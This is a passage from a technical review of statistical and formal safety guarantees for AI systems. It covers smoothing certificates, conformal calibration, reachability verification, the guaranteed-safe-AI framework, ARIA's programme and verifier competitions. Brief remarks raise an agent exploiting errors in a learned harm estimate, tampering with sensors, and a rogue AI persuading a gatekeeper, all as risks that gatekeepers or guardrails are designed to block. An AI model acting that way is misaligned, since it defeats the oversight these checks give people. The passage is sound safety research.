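| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
| 1,950 | 0.9965 | 1.35 |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 1.91 |
| 7 billion | 0.999999999 | 3.0 |

Increasing the number of runs from 100 to 100,000 multiplies the radius by only 2.5. More noise would raise the cap but also make the images harder to recognise.

Smoothing with normal noise suits the ℓ2 distance but does much worse for ℓ∞, where the attacker may change every colour value at once. If an image has *d* values and each moves by ε, the ℓ2 length of the change is ε√*d*. An ImageNet image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so √*d* is 388. Even the radius of 1.91 from 100,000 unanimous runs therefore covers an ℓ∞ change of only about 1.25 brightness steps out of 255. On the much smaller CIFAR-10 images, the same radius covers almost 9 steps.

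Yang, Duan and colleagues proved in 2020 that, with any kind of noise, the largest useful ℓ∞ radius shrinks in proportion to 1/√*d* for certificates that use only the vote shares.

### Controlling an average error

Conformal risk control is a general method for keeping an average error below a chosen limit α. It needs a system with an adjustable threshold λ, where raising λ makes the system more cautious and never adds errors. It also needs *n* calibration examples that are exchangeable with the next input, meaning that every ordering of the *n* + 1 examples is equally likely.

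The developer counts the errors on the calibration examples at each threshold and adds one, as if the next input were certain to be an error. The method then picks the lowest λ for which

(errors + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ α.

The expected error rate on the next input is then at most α. With 500 examples and α set to 5%, the threshold may allow up to 24 errors. With fewer than 19 examples, even a threshold that produces no errors on them cannot guarantee the 5% limit.

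Zargarbashi and colleagues use this to avoid most of the computation in smoothing. Their proxy certificate adds noise to the image once, runs the network once and approves the label if its score is above λ. They choose λ by running the full smoothing certificate on a few hundred unlabelled images. The proxy makes an error when it approves a label that smoothing could not certify.

An attacker's small change to the image might raise the score as well as alter the label. Because the proxy's input is noisy, the smoothing formula limits how much the attacker can raise the chance of approval. The researchers therefore calibrate on unaltered images with a stricter limit, Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) − *r*/σ). For α = 5%, σ = 0.5 and a radius *r* = 0.14, this limit is about 2.7%.

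The table compares results on ImageNet at radius 0.14, which is the 36/255 at which Hu and colleagues certified their Lipschitz network LipNeXt.

| Method | Guarantee | Images certified | Certified accuracy | Network runs per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LipNeXt | Certain for every input | – | 41.2% | 1 |
| Smoothing | 99.9% confidence for every input | 70.06% | 56.1% | 2,000 |
| Proxy alone | At most 5% false approvals on average | 56.11% | 48.5% | 51 |
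| Proxy, with smoothing for the images it rejects | At most 5% false approvals on average | 72.35% | – | 829 |

The proxy needs only one run for certification and uses the other 50 to choose the label by vote. The comparison is rough because LipNeXt has a different architecture, but it shows why people accept weaker guarantees. Zargarbashi and colleagues describe soundness as a new dimension in the trade-off between the computation required and the range of models a method can handle.

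The proxy's measured error was 2.29%, well under the limit of 5% and close to the stricter limit of 2.7%. The combined method certifies 2.29 percentage points more images than smoothing alone, and these extra images are the proxy's errors. (An error of this kind does not prove that an attack exists, only that smoothing could not rule one out.)

Smoothing also works on text if the noise deletes random tokens instead of changing colours. For a classifier that sorts news articles into four topics, the full certificate covered 89.3% of articles against one inserted token, and the proxy covered 70.7%. Against five inserted tokens, coverage fell to 14.6% and 4.5%.

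The proxy can also become useless. The stricter limit shrinks as the radius grows, reaching about 0.08% at radius 0.75. Confirming such a low rate takes at least 1,200 calibration images, but the researchers used at most 500, so the proxy certified nothing, while smoothing certified 45.5% of the images. A version that uses 20,000 noisy runs per calibration image did better. With a larger network, it certified 38.9% of images at the same radius, compared with 59.8% for smoothing.

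### Correcting a learned value function

When a system has too many state variables for a Hamilton–Jacobi grid, a neural network can approximate the value function. A positive value should mean that a state is safe, but the network makes mistakes, and some states it assigns positive values are unsafe.

Lin and Bansal (2022), in *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability*, correct for errors in the learned value function by raising the value a state must exceed to count as safe. The learned function also defines a controller, which steers towards higher values. The correction δ is the highest learned value of any state from which this controller fails, so every state with a learned value above δ is safe under the controller.

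Finding δ exactly would mean checking infinitely many states. Scenario optimization replaces them with a random sample:

1. Draw *N* random states with learned values above the current δ.
2. Simulate the controller from each of them.
3. If any run fails, raise δ to the highest learned value among the failures and draw a new sample.
4. Stop when a whole round produces no failures.

With confidence 1 − β, at most a fraction ε of the remaining set is then unsafe, provided that

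*N* ≥ (2/ε) × (ln(1/β) + 1).

For ε = 0.001 and β = 10⁻¹⁶, this gives *N* = 75,683 states per round, however many state variables the system has. Raising the confidence requires few additional states, because *N* grows only with the logarithm of 1/β.

To test the method on a poor network, Lin and Bansal stopped training early on a task where a simulated car must avoid a round obstacle with a radius of 25 centimetres. The procedure ended after four rounds with a correction of 0.3728, so a state counted as safe only if the network predicted a clearance of more than 37 centimetres, which is greater than the obstacle's radius.

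A single bad prediction can determine the whole correction. In a later paper, Lin and Bansal (2023), in *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, therefore allow some failures. If *k* of *N* simulated states fail, they find an ε for which

Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(*N*, *i*) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ⁱ ≤ β.

The left side is the probability of seeing *k* or fewer failures if a fraction ε of the set were unsafe. In one set of states for three cars that must avoid one another, 731 of 3,684,118 simulations failed, which gives 90% confidence that at least 99.979% of the set is safe. For the same cars, lowering the required safety from 99.999% to 99.974% enlarged the certified set from 56% to 81% of the states considered.

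Lin and Bansal derived the same inequality from conformal prediction, the older method that conformal risk control extends. They also proved that the most common form of conformal prediction reduces to scenario optimization, so both methods give the same bound for this task.

### When the correction leaves nothing

If the network gives its highest value to a state from which the machine crashes, no state has a value above the threshold δ, and the certified set is empty. Allowing a few failures helps only if failures are rare. When Lin and Bansal tried to certify a rocket that had to land without entering no-go zones, no set of states reached 99.99% safety. They then retrained the network on the simulated outcomes, giving extra weight to states whose values had been too high. After retraining, the certified set covered 19% of the states considered.

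Feng, Qiu and Bansal (2025), in *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis*, show how much a network's training affects the share of states it can certify as safe. They trained one network only to reduce how much its output violated the Hamilton–Jacobi equation. They trained another only on approximate solutions, found by simulating many command sequences and keeping the best. Their own method uses both kinds of training. The table gives the share of all states that each network could certify at 99.9% safety.

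| System | State variables | Equation only | Simulated solutions only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical drone | 2, plus 1 parameter | 0% | 0% | 24.62% |
| Model racing car | 7 | 0% | 0% | 76.08% |
| Quadrotor | 13 | 71.26% | 42.99% | 93.69% |
| Publisher–subscriber system | 40 | 38.21% | – | 97.14% |

The vertical drone problem is small enough to solve on a grid, which shows that the true safe set is 26.22% of all states. The best network recovers almost all of it, so the two zeros in that row come from bad networks, not the correction procedure. For the racing car, the certified set was still empty with simulated solutions from 150,000 starting states, but jumped to 53.4% of all states with 210,000.

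Feng and colleagues then let the racing car's learned controller intervene when an ordinary driving program was heading for danger. They ran 30 simulated drives of up to 25 seconds from certified states. Every drive ended in a collision without the intervention, and none did with it.

### Proving the error bound instead

Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)*, keep the learned value function but insist on certainty. The true value function satisfies the Hamilton–Jacobi equation exactly, while a learned one leaves a remainder. They prove that if the remainder is at most ε₂ everywhere, and the error at the final time *T* is at most ε₁, then the learned value at time *t* is within

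ε₁ + ε₂(*T* − *t*)

of the true one. States with learned values above this bound are certainly outside the reachable set, states below minus the bound are certainly inside, and the rest are undecided.

To prove that the remainder is small everywhere, the method uses an SMT solver, a program that either finds values that satisfy a formula or proves that none exist. The solver searches for a state and time at which the remainder is too large. If it finds one, the method retrains the network around that point and runs the solver again.

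The worked example has two state variables, position and velocity, and a network with 16 neurons. The solver took 1,367 seconds to prove an error bound of 0.30. It refuted a bound of 0.27 in 22 seconds, but proved it after retraining. It then proved 0.243 in 5,537 seconds. Training could not reach the next target, 0.2187. Solanki and colleagues acknowledge that the solver limits the size of the network. Feng and colleagues' networks have three layers of 512 neurons, so this kind of proof is unlikely to work for them soon. An engineer could put a measured error into the formula instead, but the result would no longer be a formal certificate.

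### Errors that gather in the rare cases

The errors that an average guarantee allows may fall on the inputs that matter most. When Zargarbashi and colleagues checked their proxy on CIFAR-10 at radius 0.12, smoothing could not confirm about 12% of the certificates that the proxy gave to pictures of cats and deer, compared with 3.8% for ships and about 6% across all classes. The 6% is compatible with the 5% limit because the limit counts errors as a share of all images, not only those with a certificate, but a user looking at a certificate would probably want to know the 6% figure.

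A developer can calibrate a separate threshold for each class, but this requires more data and helps only with groups identified in advance. Zargarbashi and colleagues recommend the proxy for uses that tolerate some errors, such as auditing large datasets or deciding which inputs need the full certificate.

The average also covers all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, point out that with one fixed calibration set, the success rate can fall below the target. By their formula, a developer who aims for 95% with 99 examples has a 44% chance of falling short. The shortfall is usually small, and it shrinks as the calibration set grows. In Lin and Bansal's guarantee, β explicitly limits the chance of an unlucky sample.

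### When the future differs from the calibration data

Exchangeability fails if conditions change after calibration, and sometimes the safety method itself changes them. Tabbara and colleagues study a safety filter that lets an ordinary controller act until a learned value function predicts danger, then switches to a safer controller. They collected calibration data with the uncorrected value function. The corrected one gives lower values, so the deployed filter switches earlier and the machine visits different states. They acknowledge that this may break exchangeability, so they calibrate again by running the finished filter from random starting states and counting each whole run as one example. The new result applies to the deployed filter, but only if its starting states in use resemble those in the second calibration.

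The proxy certificate needs this resemblance only for the original images, before an attacker alters them. The guarantee does not cover an attacker who also chooses which images to submit, for example by sending only cats and deer. Developers who notice such a change can recalibrate on recent inputs, which do not need labels.

Lin and Bansal's percentages depend on how they sampled the states. A real machine does not visit states at random. If traffic keeps pushing a car into the same small region of the certified set, we can learn little about that region from a failure rate of 0.1% across the whole set.

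### A small missed probability can be a large gap

Some methods estimate the reachable set by simulating many runs and drawing a shape around the end points. A typical guarantee limits the probability that a new run ends outside the shape. Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026) object in *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* that the missed part may be improbable but still extend far from the rest of the set, for example as a thin spike with an obstacle at its tip. They therefore measure error by the Hausdorff distance between the estimated and true sets, which is the greatest distance from any point in either set to the nearest point in the other.

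A limit on the missed probability does imply a limit on this distance if the starting set has no thin spikes, the sampling neglects no part of it, and neighbouring states separate at a limited rate *L*. But the number of samples needed then grows roughly as

(*R* × e^(*LT*) / *r*)ⁿ,

where *R* is the size of the starting set, *T* the time covered, *r* the permitted error and *n* the number of state variables. Liu and colleagues prove that no way of processing independent samples can avoid this growth in the worst case. With *R*, *L* and *T* all equal to 1, an error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, their lower bound is about 210 samples for two state variables and 46 trillion for twelve. Doubling the time covered multiplies the figure for twelve variables by about 163,000.

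The lower bound does not apply when engineers choose each new starting state based on earlier results. Liu and colleagues tried this on simulated robot arms. Their fitted curves imply that, with independent samples, halving the error took about 12 times as many samples for four state variables and 65 times as many for eight. Choosing the states deliberately reduced these factors to about 7 and 23, but the problem still became much harder with more variables.

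This does not contradict Lin and Bansal's 75,683 samples, which suffice for any number of state variables. Their method bounds the share of starting states that fail, not how far the failures extend. That share is the right measure if starting states occur in operation as often as they do in the sampling. If an adversary or a fault can steer the machine into the part that the sample missed, that part's low probability offers no protection.

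## Quantitative guarantees for whole AI systems

Statistical guarantees hold only while the future resembles the sample. Advocates of guaranteed safe AI expect this condition to fail for advanced AI systems, which will face hostile users and create situations nobody has sampled. They want to describe the world in an explicit mathematical model and prove, relative to that model, that the probability of harm is low. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and 15 colleagues, cites civil engineering as a precedent. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

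### World model, specification and verifier

Robustness certificates describe how a network's output depends on its input. Harm also depends on what happens after the output leaves the computer, so a proof about harm has to include a description of the world. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore add a world model to the usual specification and verifier. The world model has to predict what would happen if the AI system produced a given output, and it should cover every future effect that matters for safety. The specification should express how much risk society is willing to take, ideally after collective deliberation.

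One example is a machine that makes DNA to order. The world model relates molecular structures to disease, and the specification requires the machine to refuse any sequence that someone could use to make a pathogen or a toxin. For each order, the verifier must show that the risk of harmful use is below a conservative limit.

If the verifier approves an output, the guarantee holds even if nobody understands the network that produced it. In many versions of the plan, a "gatekeeper" between the AI system and the world lets an output through only if it comes with a valid proof.

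### What the levels rank

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide if it worked. For world models there are six levels:

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None. Assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data and the code |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of causal models, which people can test against models they already trust |
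| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of the laws of physics |
| 5 | None. The specification has to hold in every possible world |

A proof at level 5 would be the strongest, but few interesting claims about outcomes are true in every possible world. A sorting program can return a sorted list whatever happens outside the computer, but a household robot would hurt someone in some imaginable world, so a sound verifier could never confirm that it is harmless. Engineers can mix levels within one system, for example by using a strict model for the sensors and a weaker one for the people nearby.

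Specifications fall into eight levels. At level 0 there is no specification, so every system passes and any guarantee is vacuous. At level 1 people judge whether the system is safe, and at level 2 a black-box AI interprets a rule written in ordinary language. Neither is precise enough for a formal proof. Level 3 consists of hand-written formal rules for limited properties, such as avoiding collisions. At level 4 the rules are still logical formulas, but neural networks supply the meaning of some of the concepts. At level 5 an AI system writes the parts of the specification and people audit them, and level 6 is a comprehensive specification written by hand. Level 7 would encode everything people might want in every context.

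The verifier's scale has the most levels, and it separates proof from testing:

| Level | What the verifier does | What it has ruled out when it stops |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1–3 | Runs tests, from improvised ones to randomly generated ones | Failures in the tests it ran |
| 4–5 | Searches automatically for failures, without or with access to the system's internals | Failures on the inputs it tried |
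| 6–7 | Runs a search that would cover every input if it continued forever | Failures on the inputs it tried |
| 8 | Runs a search and calculates how much it has not yet covered | Failures in the part it covered |
| 9 | Proves an upper limit on the probability of failure, which may be zero | Any higher probability, if the world model is right |
| 10 | Does the same with a proof short enough for people to read | The same |

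Dalrymple and colleagues write that strong guarantees need level 8, 9 or 10, but their definition of guaranteed safe AI also admits guarantees that hold only in the limit of unlimited computation. When such a guarantee relies on a search, stopping the search after any finite time rules out failures only on the inputs already tried.

None of the levels specifies how tight a bound must be. A verifier that reported "the probability of harm is at most 100%" for every system would satisfy the description of level 9, because that statement is sound. Users can therefore tell from a high level what kind of guarantee to expect, but they still have to check the bound itself.

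### How a harm bound becomes empty

Suppose an AI system that runs a power grid proposes to switch off a line for repairs. If the backup line then fails, there is an even chance of a blackout. An engineer could give the verifier any of three world models (all the numbers here are invented):

- In the narrow model, the backup line fails with a probability of exactly 1%. The probability of a blackout is then 0.5%.
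- In the wider model, the failure probability may be anything from 1% to 10%, because nobody knows how well the line has aged. A sound verifier has to use the worst value, which gives 5%.
- The widest model also lets the human operators do anything, including cutting the power themselves. The worst case is then a certain blackout, so the bound is 100%.

The 100% comes from how Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people. An accurate model of human behaviour would probably be too complicated for anyone to audit, so they propose listing possible behaviours without giving them probabilities. The verifier then has to prove safety for every behaviour on the list. This keeps the model readable, but one disastrous behaviour on the list makes the bound vacuous.

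The narrow model gives the tightest bound, but that bound is worth little if the model is wrong. Let *b* be the proved bound and *c* the probability that the model includes the truth. If the model is wrong, anything could happen, so the overall probability of harm is at most

*c* × *b* + (1 − *c*).

| World model | Proved bound | Probability that the model includes the truth | Overall bound |
|---|---|---|---|
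| Narrow | 0.5% | 90% | 10.45% |
| Wider | 5% | 98% | 6.9% |
| Widest | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With these numbers, the wider model gives the best overall guarantee even though its proved bound is ten times looser than the narrow model's. No proof can bring the overall bound below 1 − *c*, so an engineer who is 98% sure of the model cannot guarantee a chance of harm below 2%. The 98% is itself a judgement that no verifier has checked.

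Modelling errors also accumulate over time. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a world model that is wrong with probability at most ε at each of *n* steps. A system that is provably safe relative to the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a controller that acts ten times a second, with ε at one in a million, the guaranteed probability of safety is 96% for an hour, 42% for a day and 0.2% for a week. Advocates therefore suggest verifying a system for a short period and switching to a simpler backup if no new proof is ready by the end of it.

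### The worst among the plausible theories

Bengio and colleagues use data to set the range of theories the world model should include. The guardrail they illustrate with a committee of wise people bounds the harm from an action by the worst prediction among the plausible theories. Each theory has a prior probability, assigned before any data arrive, and a posterior probability that takes the data into account.

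A number α between 0 and 1 determines which theories count as plausible. The guardrail ranks them by posterior probability and keeps a theory if its posterior is at least α times the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. Here is an invented example with five theories, each with a prior of 20%:

| Theory | Posterior | Posterior ÷ running total | Predicted probability of harm |
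|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 1 | 1% |
| B | 25% | 0.29 | 2% |
| C | 10% | 0.105 | 5% |
| D | 4% | 0.0404 | 30% |
| E | 1% | 0.01 | 90% |

Averaging the five predictions, weighted by posterior probability, gives a harm probability of 3.7%, which would be far too low if theory D or E were true.

Bengio and colleagues prove that the highest prediction among the kept theories is at least as high as the true probability of harm, at all times and for all actions, with a probability of at least 1 − δ. The condition is that

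α < δ × (the prior probability of the true theory).

In the example that prior is 0.2, so the required confidence fixes how small α has to be:

| Confidence (1 − δ) | α must be below | Theories kept | Harm bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.10 | A, B, C | 5% |
| 80% | 0.04 | A, B, C, D | 30% |
| 95% | 0.01 | All five | 90% |

At 95% confidence, theory E sets the bound, although the data have made it very unlikely. A larger collection of theories tends to make this worse. With a thousand equally probable theories, α must be below 0.00005 for the same confidence, so even very implausible theories stay in the set. But a smaller collection is more likely to leave out the true theory, and the guarantee requires the collection to include it with a prior above zero.

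The paper also has a weaker bound that is easier to compute. It multiplies each theory's posterior by the probability of harm that theory predicts, takes the largest product, and divides it by δ times the prior of the true theory. In the example, theory D has the largest product, 0.012. At 95% confidence the divisor is 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01, so the upper bound on the probability of harm is 1.2. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this bound can be much larger than 1.

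More data can help, because theories that predict badly lose posterior probability. If the observations are independent and come from a fixed distribution, the true theory eventually dominates the others. From some point on, the theory with the largest product of posterior and predicted harm never understates the danger. But the theorem does not specify how much data this takes, so a user cannot tell whether that point has come. When an AI system acts, it influences what it observes next, so the data are no longer independent.

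### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has a random set of up to ten features, and a hidden rule determines which features pay. An arm's average reward is the number of paying features it has, and each actual reward varies randomly around that average. If a reward exceeds a threshold, the machine explodes and the game ends, so the agent's goal of getting high rewards conflicts with safety.

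There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible rules, all equally probable at the start. Before each of up to 25 moves, the guardrail rejects every arm whose harm bound is above a limit *C*. If it rejects all ten, the game ends. The researchers ran 10,000 games for each setting and compared the guardrail with one that averages over the theories and one that is given the true rule.

With α close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so few games ended in an explosion, but the agent earned little reward. Raising *C* did not help much, because the bound usually overstated the danger. With α close to 1, the guardrail rarely intervened and explosions were frequent. At values in between, the guardrail performed much like simple averaging, sometimes with more explosions and a lower reward.

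The theorem guarantees nothing for most of that range. In this experiment, it guarantees that the bound holds with a probability of at least 1 − 1,024α, which is negative when α is above about 0.001. At the larger values of α, the bound held much more often than guaranteed, mainly because the guardrail overestimated the harm from fairly safe arms. However, it usually underestimated the harm from arms with a 50% chance of exploding.

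A limit on the risk of each action also guarantees little over a whole game. The cheating guardrail used the exact danger of every arm, yet with *C* = 0.1 it often let the machine explode. If every move has a 10% chance of causing an explosion, the chance of at least one explosion in 25 moves is about 93%.

Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution as an open problem. Some simple theories fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions, because the data never test those predictions. They suggest, for example, that a mentor could demonstrate safe behaviour to give the system evidence against such theories. They also ask how to stop the agent from finding and exploiting errors in a learned harm estimate.

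The extra caution is useful in one case, where one theory predicts actual harm and another predicts the harm that sensors record. No observation can distinguish the two theories while the sensors work. A guardrail with a small enough α is likely to keep both under consideration, so it can block the first attempt to tamper with the sensors if the first theory counts tampering as harm.

### Objections to the world model

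In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) supports formal verification as one method among several but thinks its advocates in AI safety overstate what it can do. Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a tool with about a million users that tests programs on randomly generated inputs. The talk's main objection to the three-component plan is that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". Someone who doubted that an AI system was safe now has to be convinced instead that the world model matches the world and that the verification is sound. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time listing possible dangers and examining each one directly.

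DNA synthesis is the talk's main example. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro had proposed that synthesis machines formally verify that their products are safe for humans. But biologists do not know what much of the genetic material in the human body does, and working out the effects of a new sequence would require quantum chemistry. Hatfield-Dodds estimates that filling these gaps would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

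Other critics stress that a proof is always about symbols. Engineers formally verified software for the spacecraft that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but the proof covered errors in the program, not parachutes or broken transistors. These critics argue that predicting a new virus's effects exactly would require simulating the entire human body, starting from measurements that nobody can make. Even with a perfect proof about a DNA machine, a buyer would have to inspect the hardware to know that the proof applies to it.

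Advocates reply that the model only has to over-approximate the world, not predict it exactly. To show that a virus cannot infect people, they suggest checking whether any of its proteins could help it enter a human cell, a far smaller problem than simulating a body. Because it over-approximates, this check would also reject some useful gene therapies. But it is sound only if the predictions never miss a protein that could help the virus enter a cell. Even then, it would not rule out toxins, which can harm people without infecting them.

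Another reply is to change the specification so that the gatekeeper checks only whether each ordered sequence is on a list approved by a biosafety board. Engineers could plausibly prove that a machine does this. The board would then have to decide which sequences are harmless, which is the hard question, and this supports Hatfield-Dodds's point that the problem has moved. Moving it can still be worthwhile, because the board can take its time examining each sequence, and a rogue AI system cannot use persuasion to get the machine to make anything else.

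*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* responds more generally to the objection that the world is too complex to model. It argues that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit so others can check them. It also argues that an AI system could be a serious danger only if it could carry out complicated plans reliably, which would require the world to be predictable enough to model accurately. This second argument seems weak, because an attacker needs to predict the results of only one plan that works, whereas a verifier has to cover every plan the system might choose and everything that might result.

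Hatfield-Dodds also objects that verification tools cannot handle networks with billions of weights, and that a proof that treats a computer's rounded numbers as exact may not apply to the real network. Advocates largely accept this for today's large models, so they want the gatekeeper to check the outputs instead. They would also confine powerful AI to solving formally stated problems. Hatfield-Dodds answers that less restricted systems will outcompete such tools, and that a simple loop that repeatedly queries the tool for the next action turns it into an agent. Advocates agree that the conversion is easy and conclude that critical infrastructure needs its own gatekeepers.

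Advocates and critics of these guarantees disagree less about scope than their argument suggests. Advocates concede that their method does not suit chatbots, because nobody can formally specify safety for open-ended conversation. They consider it more promising for power grids and supply chains, where the science is well understood. Critics doubt that anyone can over-approximate human psychology without making the model vacuous, and most of the dangers that worry both sides involve people.

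### ARIA's change of course

The largest practical attempt at guaranteed safe AI in these sources is a £59 million programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public research funder. According to its first thesis, published in early 2024 when Dalrymple was programme director, the programme would show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical industries under mathematical guarantees. Success would also serve a political aim by helping to build a consensus that developers should deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers.

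In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the imminent selection of a team to develop specialised AI systems that could use the programme's modelling and proof tools. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He thought general-purpose models would probably soon acquire the necessary skills anyway, so a dedicated team seemed much less valuable. ARIA later moved the £18 million set aside for the specialised systems to the tools themselves.

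ARIA also dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. Existing projects continued, including one on pharmaceutical supply chains. The physical applications were meant to demonstrate a much safer way of deploying AI than a general-purpose chat interface. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the plan relied on the hypothesis that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available, and this hypothesis proved false.

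Ammann's revised thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, gives two reasons for the programme's new direction. AI had progressed faster than expected, and a timely international consensus on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme therefore aims to make society more resilient, starting with secure software. It is building open-source tools that large numbers of AI agents can use to write models, specifications and proofs. It still plans to work on power grids, medical devices and other physical systems later.

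Neither reason for the pivot is that the guarantees proved vacuous, and ARIA says it believes in the programme's vision as strongly as before. The pivot is therefore poor evidence for the critics' view that useful world models are out of reach. However, the programme's first demonstrations will come from software, where the world model is easiest to write, so they will leave the dispute about physical systems mostly unresolved.

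The revised thesis addresses a version of Hatfield-Dodds's concern. Ammann writes that as machines take over the search for proofs, trust concentrates in the specifications and the assumptions around them. The programme is funding ways for people to examine these, such as tools that reveal hidden assumptions and unexpected cases. It also plans monitors that compare the running system with its world model and raise an alarm when the two diverge.

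### Proofs for 123 software libraries

The best evidence that AI can greatly reduce the effort of producing proofs now comes from software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which the AI model Claude proved security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The project took a few weeks, whereas such proofs used to take experts years.

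The specifications came from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of generated inputs through a chosen entry point to see whether it crashes. The researchers turned each test into a statement about all inputs under 64 megabytes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that, for any such input, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check the programmer wrote into the code). Claude wrote the proofs, and the core of the Rocq proof assistant checked them, so nobody had to trust Claude's reasoning.

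These guarantees are far from vacuous, because they cover more than 2 to the power of 500 million possible inputs below the limit. Fuzzing could only ever try a tiny fraction of those. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years, and it patched bugs so that the proofs would succeed. It found no proof for some other programs, and Anthropic is publishing their specifications too.

The guarantees do not cover inputs of 64 megabytes or more, or parts of a library that the tests never reach. A program that exits normally with a wrong answer still satisfies the specification. The world model is a RISC-V processor running a single-threaded program under Linux with a fixed amount of memory. RISC-V is an open processor design that is comparatively easy to model, but most servers use other designs.

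That last restriction may soon disappear. Eight days after Anthropic's announcement, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a machine-checked proof covering the complete run of a Linux program on x86, the processor family in most servers and many personal computers. Zellic and V12 also used frontier AI models guided by human experts. Leip notes that x86 is considerably harder to model than RISC-V.

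Both projects support the part of the plan that concerns the verifier. Critics had mostly granted that AI would help with proofs but doubted that it would help as much with models and specifications. In Anthropic's project, human programmers had already written the tests that supplied the specifications, and a processor's designers decide and document its behaviour. There is no such documentation for the environment around a DNA machine or a power grid.

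## How looseness is measured and reported

All five approaches can produce loose guarantees, and a reader usually can't tell from the guarantee alone whether it is loose. "At least 35% of these images are robust" is true whether the real share is 36% or 60%. Readers need a second number to tell these cases apart, and authors choose whether to report one.

### Measuring the gap

Comparing a bound with its trivial value shows whether a guarantee is vacuous, but not how loose it is. An error bound of 40% is equally far from its trivial value whether the true error is 39% or 5%.

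A sandwich does measure looseness, because it limits the true value from both sides. Suppose a classifier labels 90% of test images correctly, 60% stay correct under attack, and a verifier proves robustness for 35%. The images then fall into four groups:

- 10% are wrong without any attack.
- 30% are correct until the attack changes them, so they are certainly not robust.
- 35% are certainly robust.
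- 25% have survived the attack, but the verifier has not proved them robust.

The true share of robust images lies between 35% and 60%. The 25-point gap probably includes both vulnerable images that the attack missed and robust images for which the proof was too loose. A stronger attack could lower the 60%, and a better verifier could raise the 35%. The gap was about 72 points for De Palma's adversarially trained network and 0.9 points for AD-CERT on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255.

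Looseness is easier to check for generalization bounds, because the error on held-out data directly estimates the true value. Lamb and colleagues report both the bound and the held-out error. For reachable sets, the natural measure is the size of the computed set divided by the size of the true set. Engineers rarely know the true set, so they compare the computed set with simulations or, as Lin and colleagues did for their rover, with another tool's result.

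Many papers count timeouts together with the images that the verifier refuted, although only the refuted images are known to be weak. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, list them separately for six networks that went through certified training. Two of these networks classify CIFAR-10 images and differ only in width. The verifier had up to 1,000 seconds per image, at radius 2/255:

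| Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out | Range for the true robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% | 66.0–72.6% |
| Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% | 60.3–74.6% |

The standard network's certified accuracy is almost six points higher than the wide network's. However, the ranges overlap, so the wide network may well be more robust but harder to verify.

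### What a perfect score leaves out

VNN-COMP is a yearly competition for neural network verifiers. Each instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) gives the scoring rules. A tool gets 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, nothing for "unknown" or a timeout, and −150 for a wrong answer. Guessing therefore raises a tool's expected score only if it is right more than about 94% of the time. The organisers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100, and add up each tool's scores across benchmarks.

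The winner in 2025 was α,β-CROWN, which combines CROWN-style bounds with branch and bound. The organisers published two rankings, and in the one that tolerates tiny rounding differences in counterexamples, it scored the maximum 1,600 points on the 16 main benchmarks. A tool scores 100 on a benchmark if no other tool does better, so α,β-CROWN could reach the maximum while leaving 124 of the 2,699 instances unsolved.

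The overall share of solved instances, 95%, is also flattering. Of the 2,699 instances, 1,080 concern two small text classifiers with 128 hidden nodes each, and α,β-CROWN solved all of them. It did much worse on some image benchmarks. The table shows its results in both years, with the 2026 figures from Ladner and colleagues' report:

| Benchmark | Instances | Proved / refuted / unsolved, 2025 | Proved / refuted / unsolved, 2026 |
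|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 100 / 29 / 71 | 127 / 33 / 40 |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 137 / 38 / 25 | 139 / 38 / 23 |
| Vision transformers | 200 | 125 / 0 / 75 | 123 / 0 / 77 |
| Object detection (YOLO) | 72 | 61 / 0 / 11 | 66 / 0 / 6 |
| Traffic signs | 45 | 0 / 43 / 2 | 0 / 36 / 9 |
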